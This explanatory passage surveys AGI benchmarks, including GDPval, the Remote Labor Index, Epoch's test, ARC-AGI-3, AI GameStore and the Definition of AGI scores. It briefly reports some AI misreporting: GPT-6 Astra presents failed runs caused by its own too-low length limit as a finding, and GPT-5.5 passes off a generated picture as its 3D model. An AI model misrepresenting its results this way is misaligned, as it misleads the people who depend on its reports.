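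The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3 percent, then used it on two newer models. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as the human judges did. One project shows how an automatic judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly showing its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model was crude and misshapen.

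### Why one model can score 71 percent and 2.5 percent

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but it completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Length seems the obvious explanation, since the average Remote Labor Index project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each hour's worth of work right, and fails the whole task if it gets any hour wrong. It would then succeed at 70 percent of seven-hour tasks (0.95^7) but only 23 percent of 29-hour projects (0.95^29).

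The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, whereas this model predicts that they would fall. Current systems fail at some work that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Results on a third battery, APEX-Agents, also fit the model poorly. Its tasks, which cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take people only about two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 percent. The comparison is loose, though, because its makers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI models.

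The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files, while most Remote Labor Index projects produce work that has to be looked at or listened to. Brand and Burnham cite AI systems' general weakness at multimedia work. They also note that the early harnesses were poorly suited to it, because the agents used a Linux desktop, which does not run programs such as Photoshop.

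A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index is also judged as a whole, and a client who receives good pictures and a broken 3D model will reject all of it. GDPval tasks usually produce something smaller, such as the spreadsheet with the quote. Both tests supply everything the system needs to know in a single brief, so it never has to find out what the client really wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request left out some of the context.

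The scoring rules are similar, because the Remote Labor Index's automation rate, like GDPval's rate of wins and ties, counts how often a model's work is judged at least as good as a professional's. But the judges answer different questions. GDPval's experts say which of two pieces of work is better, and they can prefer the model's without deciding whether anyone should pay for it. Judges on the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the work, and one serious flaw is enough for them to reject it.

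### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The judges in both batteries are outsiders who have no further use for the work they judge. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The idea came from a one-person trial earlier in 2026, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. In that trial, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have started again.

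*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports the larger version. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. If a person had submitted the same work, all of it would have been rejected or sent back for revision, so both models would have scored zero on an acceptance rate like the Remote Labor Index's.

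*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

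In research, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. In one case from the October report, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

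GDPval and the Remote Labor Index hardly test research judgement, which involves deciding what is worth doing and noticing when a result is an artefact of the set-up. This is because the person who wrote the brief has already decided what the system should produce, for example that an advertisement is the right thing to make.

Epoch's test covers only one small organisation that does one sort of work. The selection of tasks also makes failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, much as Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that models could answer.

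### From paid tasks to general intelligence

A system could match the professionals on every task in GDPval and still be unable to do the 44 jobs, let alone everything else people do for a living.

Jobs include more than their documented tasks. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and drew up 202 statements of what they do. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET, the database GDPval uses to describe each occupation. The gap was smaller when measured against the tasks reported by workers who had not contributed to TaskNet's lists. O\*NET's lists covered 79 percent of those tasks, and TaskNet's covered 89 percent. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or talking to other people, such as calming an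 angry client in conversation.

Physical work is missing, and even the computer-based part of the economy is thinly covered. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, maps 29 public benchmarks onto O\*NET and finds that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent. Coverage is good for computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor for health care practitioners (12 of 89). Some people narrow their claims about AGI to fit this limited coverage. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, for example, defines AGI by intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs.

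Choosing tasks by their economic value also weights them by factors that have little to do with intelligence. A wage depends on how many people can do a job and how badly others want it done. If machines make translation almost free, translation becomes worth less, but translating a poem takes as much understanding as before. The choice of weights can change a score considerably. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost over $10,000, which is about 7 percent of the battery's total value of $144,000, but it is only 0.4 percent of the projects.

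The critics of this method don't agree on a better set of weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to pick domains by share of GDP, because the effects of AI are unevenly spread. Their battery leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields where the most capable models should matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That choice may make sense for an investor, but it produces an even less representative sample of what people can do.

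Another objection is that no single person could pass. Each GDPval task compares the model with someone who does that job for a living, so the full set compares it with specialists from 44 occupations. An accountant who matched the professionals on all five accounting tasks and failed everything else would score 5 out of 220, or 2.3 percent. Real accountants could do some of the other tasks too, but surely far fewer than half.

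Mazeika and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of test. Tests of human-level AI compare a system with an individual, such as one well-educated adult. The Remote Labor Index compares a system with the remote-work economy, which combines the skills of many different specialists. One could call a system that passed the second kind of test economy-level AI. Any one person would also score low on such a test, so a low score is weak evidence against general intelligence.

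A system could pass the economy-level test for computer work and still fail the human-level one. These batteries require more expertise than any individual has, but they don't test some abilities that nearly everybody has, such as finding the kitchen in an unfamiliar house or remembering last week's conversation. People are also general because they can learn new kinds of work, which neither battery measures. An accountant who can't animate an advertisement today might learn to in a year or two, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test only what a system can do when it first sees the task.

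The reply to these criticisms is that people usually have work in mind when they talk about AGI. Patwardhan told Axios that measuring real-world performance is a key way for OpenAI to track its progress towards AGI (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). An employer who needs insurance reports learns more from a hundred graded insurance reports than from a memory score, because the graded reports measure the work directly. Matching capability profiles to jobs requires a theory of how the two relate, and that theory could be wrong.

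Patwardhan and colleagues show how these scores translate into usefulness. They imagine an expert who first tries the model and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. In a simplified version, let *H* be the hours the task takes by hand, *r* the hours needed to check the model's work, and *w* the chance that the work is acceptable. The expected time is

$$r + (1-w)H$$

and trying the model saves time whenever *w* is greater than *r*/*H*. If checking takes an hour, a seven-hour task needs a success rate above 14 percent, which the best models on GDPval passed long ago. For a 29-hour project the threshold is only 3.4 percent. Manus was below it in October 2025, and Fable 5 is well above it, at least if money for computing is no object. So a system that fails five projects out of six can still be worth using, and its score says so quite directly.

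Epoch's chart-making task is a small example of a test result that held up in practice, since Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. But such results only predict performance on work that resembles the tasks tested. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high on these batteries, people would keep their jobs and spend more of the day planning, delegating and checking the AI's work. Neither battery tests whether a system could also take over the planning, delegating and checking.

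## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test what a system can already do, which depends heavily on its training. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that scores of this kind can't measure intelligence. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a program can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and its score then mostly reflects what the developers put in. Suppose two chess players have the same rating, but one reached it after 500 games and the other after 50 million. They would score the same on a chess test, but the first would probably do much better at a board game that neither had seen.

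Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the tasks are from anything it has met before. This is close to Wang's proposal to measure how quickly experience raises a score, but Chollet also adjusts for prior knowledge, since a system that already knows most of a game needs little practice to master the rest. A tester who accepts Chollet's definition has to find tasks that developers could not have prepared for and measure how much experience the system needs to learn them.

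### A sum over every possible environment

An older definition lacks this adjustment but covers far more tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter considered agents, meaning anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. They defined an agent's intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) its intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city, and μ is any one of them. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−*K*) is therefore larger for simpler environments. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about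 a thousandth, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long, about a millionth.

Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance requires a complete set of tasks and a weight for each, and Legg and Hutter supply both. Their measure also counts the rewards an agent earns while still learning, so a fast learner usually scores higher than a slow one. But it doesn't account for what developers built into the agent beforehand.

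Nobody can compute the measure, because *E* is infinite and no procedure can find *K* for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce the same environment and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will run forever. The result also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

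Legg and Joel Veness published a workable approximation in 2011. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, treated each program as an environment, let the agent act in it for a limited time and averaged the rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate *K*.

Random programs, however, are poor tests for comparing machines with people. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI GameStore* that a universal distribution puts most of its weight on games that people would never build or enjoy. Recent tests still average results over many unfamiliar environments, but they use games that people can learn and measure machines against human results.

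### Two puzzle tests that training data wore out

In 2019, Chollet published a paper with a test now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The rules use only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or simple geometry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

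The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Scores hardly rose until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and then jumped with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90 percent on both versions, as the commentator Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

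Some of this skill probably came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had described. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, explains the method in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. After that, few test puzzles are really new to the model. As evidence, the foundation describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in a grid into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

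### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, though a game may offer only some of these options. The picture changes only in response to the player's moves, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI model gets a prompt of five short sentences, which mostly tell it that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to submit a move.

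The foundation wants each game to test four components of intelligence together. One example is the game code-named cd82, which has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner.

- **Exploration:** The player tries the keys and sees that one rotates the container and another dips it in paint.
- **Modelling:** It works out that the rotation determines which side gets the paint.
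- **Goal-setting:** It guesses that it has to reproduce the pattern in the corner.
- **Planning and execution:** It chooses an order of rotations and dips that produces the pattern, and corrects itself if the result looks wrong.

A player who is bad at any of these will probably fail, which makes each game a composite task. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught.

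The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that prior knowledge would not help much. They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Up to a million random key presses must not get a player past any level after the first.

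Only 25 of the games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from a "semi-private" set of 55 games, and the remaining 55 are for the foundation's competition. The public games are easier and deliberately leave out many of the mechanics in the other sets, so generating millions of imitations of them helps a developer less than it did with the older puzzles.

### The human baseline and the squared score

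Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. If four or five people did, the foundation takes the third-best result. (At launch, as The Decoder reported, the foundation used the second-best of the ten players, which is a stricter standard.) If the AI system completes the level in *a* moves, its score is

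$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent. If it needs 100 moves, it scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Without the square, these scores would be 50 and 10 percent, which the foundation thought too generous to systems that try things blindly. The 100-move case can't occur in official runs, because testers stop a system once it has used five times the human baseline. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4 percent, and a system that doesn't finish within the limit gets zero for that level.

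The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A system gets a little extra credit for beating the human baseline, but not enough to make up for levels it didn't complete. The final score is the plain average over all games.

The score counts only moves, so a model can think for any length of time between them. It therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs. The leaderboard lists computing costs separately.

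When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that some people finished each game. An average person would score well below 100 percent. Someone who completes every level with 44 percent more moves than the baseline gets 48 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the same score for the average human tester on the public games, based on the official logs. Alberto puts human scores above 90 percent, which seems too high under this formula.

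### From 0.5 percent to 30 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40, GPT-5.4 with 0.20 and Grok 4.20 with 0.10.

A much simpler program had already done better on a preview of the test in 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that recorded every screen it saw and systematically tried the moves it had not yet made there. Without any training, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six games, far more than agents based on leading language models. Evidently, part of what the models lacked was the basic ability to keep track of where they had been and what they had tried.

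In May, ARC Prize analysed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. In the most common, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out how that fit into the game as a whole. In the game cd82, Opus saw both the rotation and the dipping within six moves but never combined them to copy the target.

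Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply. The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried this belief into the second level, where the mistake mattered, and never recovered.

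The two models also failed in different ways, which their scores don't show. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others and didn't turn it into a plan.

Scores rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent by mid-2026, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score was oddly low, since the model could finish Pokémon FireRed and had solved an open problem in mathematics. Its researchers reviewed the recorded games and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

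OpenAI's models reason in private before they reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and had the model summarise older material, a step known as compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

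The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison favors OpenAI because official scores come from the harder semi-private games. Chollet nevertheless accepted the main point. He saw no problem with general settings that any customer could use, provided testers report the settings and the cost, but he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of it.

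The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to write some using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With such a harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 percent in another game. Such a harness mainly adds its designer's understanding of certain games, whereas keeping a model's own reasoning adds no information about any game.

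### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness, the "Provider Adapter". The adapter retains hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, the same two changes OpenAI had tried in July. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down.

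ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six reasoning settings. They range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapter. On the standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2 percent) than with a little of it (17.5 percent). A likely explanation is that with hidden reasoning off, the model reasoned more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard score depends heavily on how much of its reasoning the model preserves.

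The foundation defends the lower figure by arguing that giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fair. The interface provides all the information needed to solve the games, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them under these conditions. Deciding what to write down is also a useful ability in itself, and Astra evidently isn't perfect at it.

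The case for the higher figure is that it measures the system people actually use. The adapter also makes the conditions more like those of the human testers, who had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9 percent score therefore seems the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation now publishes both. Even 62.7 percent is probably above what an average tester would score, if OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent is roughly right and also holds for the semi-private games.

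Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes were compact and almost algebraic, and recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

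Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, whereas the human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The 99.9 percent run cost less, about $342 per game.

The foundation also ran Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one to fight and another to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no computer to program. There is also disagreement over other tests about whether such tools should count towards a system's own ability.

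### The results of December 2026

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, with 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent. The test still separates the leading models when run with the standard harness, but it is now close to saturated with the adapter.

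Entries in the competition are open-source systems that run offline, and their makers may build them specially for the games. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent. Fields Model came second among 4,923 teams, 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Fields Model also won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 percent. Because competitors play the fully private games, these scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the commercial models. They do show that a system built for such games can score above 70 percent without being able to write a legal brief or hold a conversation.

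### Why a full score does not prove AGI

The foundation did not call Astra AGI when the model's results came out, though some people already were. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a narrow range of skills. They have a fixed format, the same move always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal that a player can reach. Learning to run a small office is different in all these ways. Clients react differently from one day to the next, and it may never be clear whether the job is finished.

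The series is meant to measure what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. Each version targets tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. This is much like the search for remaining failures that Morris and colleagues recommended, though it may seem unfair to keep changing the test. Such a search can't prove that a system is AGI. At most, the foundation could run out of ideas for new tests, and it hasn't yet. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

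A second reason for caution is that developers could train models on millions of imitations of the 25 public games, which they have had since March. The first two versions of ARC-AGI lost their value as tests because of this kind of training. The private games differ enough from the public ones to make it less useful, but a score doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from it. Chollet's definition requires testers to account for prior experience, and nobody outside the company knows what experience a commercial model has had.

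### AI GameStore

ARC-AGI-3 uses games invented for the test, so it depends on its designers' ideas of what is easy for people and hard for machines. Ying and colleagues instead use games that people already play. Ideally, they would test a system on the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning all the games that people could design and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They chose games because, they argue, people design them partly as practice for life, so together they cover nearly every human skill, from planning a campaign to judging what another player intends.

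For a first sample, Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to select games that would work as short tests. These had to be playable within a few minutes, simple enough to rebuild in JavaScript, easy to score, and playable without much specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. This left 100 games.

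Copyright and technical differences make the originals impractical to use, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description, and a language model tested the code and fixed errors. One of the researchers then played the game and told the model what to change, in about five rounds on average. Making each game took around half an hour. The same method can produce variants with new rules, and Ying and colleagues plan to add more games as new ones become popular. They publish only 10 percent of the collection. In a separate check, people rated how closely the adaptations' mechanics matched the originals at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

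For the human comparison, 106 people recruited online each played ten of the games, with one two-minute attempt at each. Seven AI models played every game three times. Because the models are too slow for real-time play, the harness paused the game after every second and prompted the model for the next second's moves. It also gave the model recent screenshots, a place for notes and a description of the game, so unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the model doesn't have to discover what the game is about.

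Raw scores aren't comparable across games, so the median human result in each game counts as 100. The overall score is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores from *n* games. The best model scored 8.5, and the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

On 30 to 40 percent of the games, the models scored below 1 percent of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10 to 30 percent, and they beat the median player at a few simple ones. An overall score of 8.5 therefore doesn't show how well a model typically plays, because it is a geometric mean, which complete failures lower sharply. A model that matched the median player on half of the games and got the minimum score of 1 on the rest would have an ordinary average of 50.5 but a geometric mean of 10.

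The models often took 20 minutes or more to complete two minutes of play. Slow reactions don't explain the low scores, though, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, which don't require speed, as at games that do.

These results are also old. The seven models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predate the big jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and today's leading models would probably do much better.

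AI GameStore also borrows from capability decomposition. Three annotators rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands of seven capabilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, learning how the game world works, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They rated the games separately and then discussed their disagreements. Ying and colleagues used these ratings to group the games and found that the models were weakest on those that depend on memory, planning or learning how the world works. This fits the failures the foundation saw in its recorded games of ARC-AGI-3.

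The collection samples human abilities better than most batteries do, because millions of players, not the tester, chose the games. But the filters removed nearly everything long, complicated or hard to score. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining games are mostly casual and cover a small part of the range they have in mind. Two minutes also leave little time for learning, and some players may already have known the original version of a game. The test is therefore further than ARC-AGI-3 from Chollet's idea of measuring how a system acquires a new skill, though it covers a wider variety of games.

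Models came close to human level only on games that make a high demand on a single capability, and did worse the more capabilities a game required. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have trouble integrating their capabilities. That may be true, but a weakness in one capability could produce the same pattern. A model with a poor memory will do badly at every game that needs memory, and a game that requires five of the seven capabilities is much more likely to need memory than a game that requires one. To tell the explanations apart, a tester would need to measure each capability alone and then check whether the model does worse on the combination than those results predict.

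## Ten cognitive domains and one score: A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, is the most detailed attempt to test AI one capability at a time. The co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory. The team defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. This requires both breadth and depth, so a system that excels at only a few things doesn't qualify, and neither does one that is mediocre at everything.

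To make the definition testable, the team turned the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains worth 10 points each. They left out touch, smell and physical skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory abilities dropped from a list of 16. The team then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

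| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from single letters to essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
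| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information after a session ends | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly and facts accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total score of 58. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed results add up to 4. The paper's website now gives a total of 57.

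GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all in these tests.

### From a domain down to its questions

Each domain divides into narrower abilities, and most of these divide again into tasks worth a point or two. Long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero, covers associative, meaningful and verbatim memory.

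Associative memory, worth 4 points, is the ability to link previously unrelated things. In one task, the tester shows the system several cartoon aliens, each with a name, and asks for the names after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user asks the system to always use the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether it still does without a reminder. The system also has to learn a named procedure, such as an invented cipher, and carry it out later on request.

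Meaningful memory (3 points) is memory for gist. The system reads a 3,000-word story, watches a film and talks with a user, and later answers questions about them. Verbatim memory (3 points) requires exact recall of material such as a limerick, a list of 10 to 20 words or the layout of a circuit diagram.

The questions have to come in a new session, with tools such as web search turned off, because otherwise the system could reread the story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 stopped learning when their training ended, and under these rules they start each session with no memory of the last one. Much of this is ordinary for people. For example, an office manager can remember on Thursday which client asked on Tuesday not to be phoned before ten.

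### Pass marks instead of a dataset

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Where a suitable dataset exists, the paper usually sets a pass mark on it and treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient. For common sense, for example, a system must score above 85 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80 percent on one of everyday moral judgement.

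Some tasks use tests written for people. A system earns both science points if it gets the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. It earns the adaptation point if it makes fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to work out a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" and notice when the rule changes without warning.

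This arrangement avoids some of the problems of MMLU and its successors. If a dataset leaks into the training data or becomes too easy, testers can replace it and keep the definition. The team also advises testers to rephrase questions.

However, the pass marks discard a lot of information. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give some of the results behind the scores (Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others). On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 got 70.8 percent, up from 43.8 percent for the older GPT-4o. People average 88.9 percent. GPT-5 fell short of the 80 percent pass mark and received none of the 2 points for visual reasoning, although it had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people.

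The 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, work the same way. One sample question is about the strategy Napoleon used to win a South African campaign that never took place. To pass, a model without web access must hallucinate on fewer than 5 percent of the questions in a test called SimpleQA. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent and got zero, as would a model that hallucinated on 6 percent. A zero can therefore mean that an ability is absent, as with long-term storage, or that it falls just short of the required level.

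The required level also varies by task. The speed tasks require the performance of an average well-educated adult. Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that uses patterns with a missing piece. A model gets full marks only if it reaches the 90th percentile of people, so nine in ten people wouldn't get full marks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes a score of 100 to be the human level, but *A Definition of AGI* describes it as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a good deal more than a university degree guarantees. The paper scores two AI models and no people, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would get.

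### One weakness, several lost points

Testing abilities separately can show why a system fails. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 10 reasoning points on visual induction. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style puzzles, and beat most people, when they get a description in words instead of the picture. When an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores dropped sharply. The models could apparently do the reasoning but had trouble processing the images.

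The same example shows that the ten domains overlap. Poor vision cost GPT-5 points in visual processing, in reasoning and in working memory, where images and video account for 4 of the 10 points. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, it scored 59.7 percent against a pass mark of 90. The team acknowledges that the abilities depend on each other and says that many tasks deliberately combine them, such as understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory. But the total then doesn't count ten separate strengths and weaknesses, because a single improvement in vision could raise three or four of the scores at once.

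### Capability contortions

The main argument in *A Definition of AGI* for testing abilities one by one is that AI systems compensate for their weaknesses. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and describes two.

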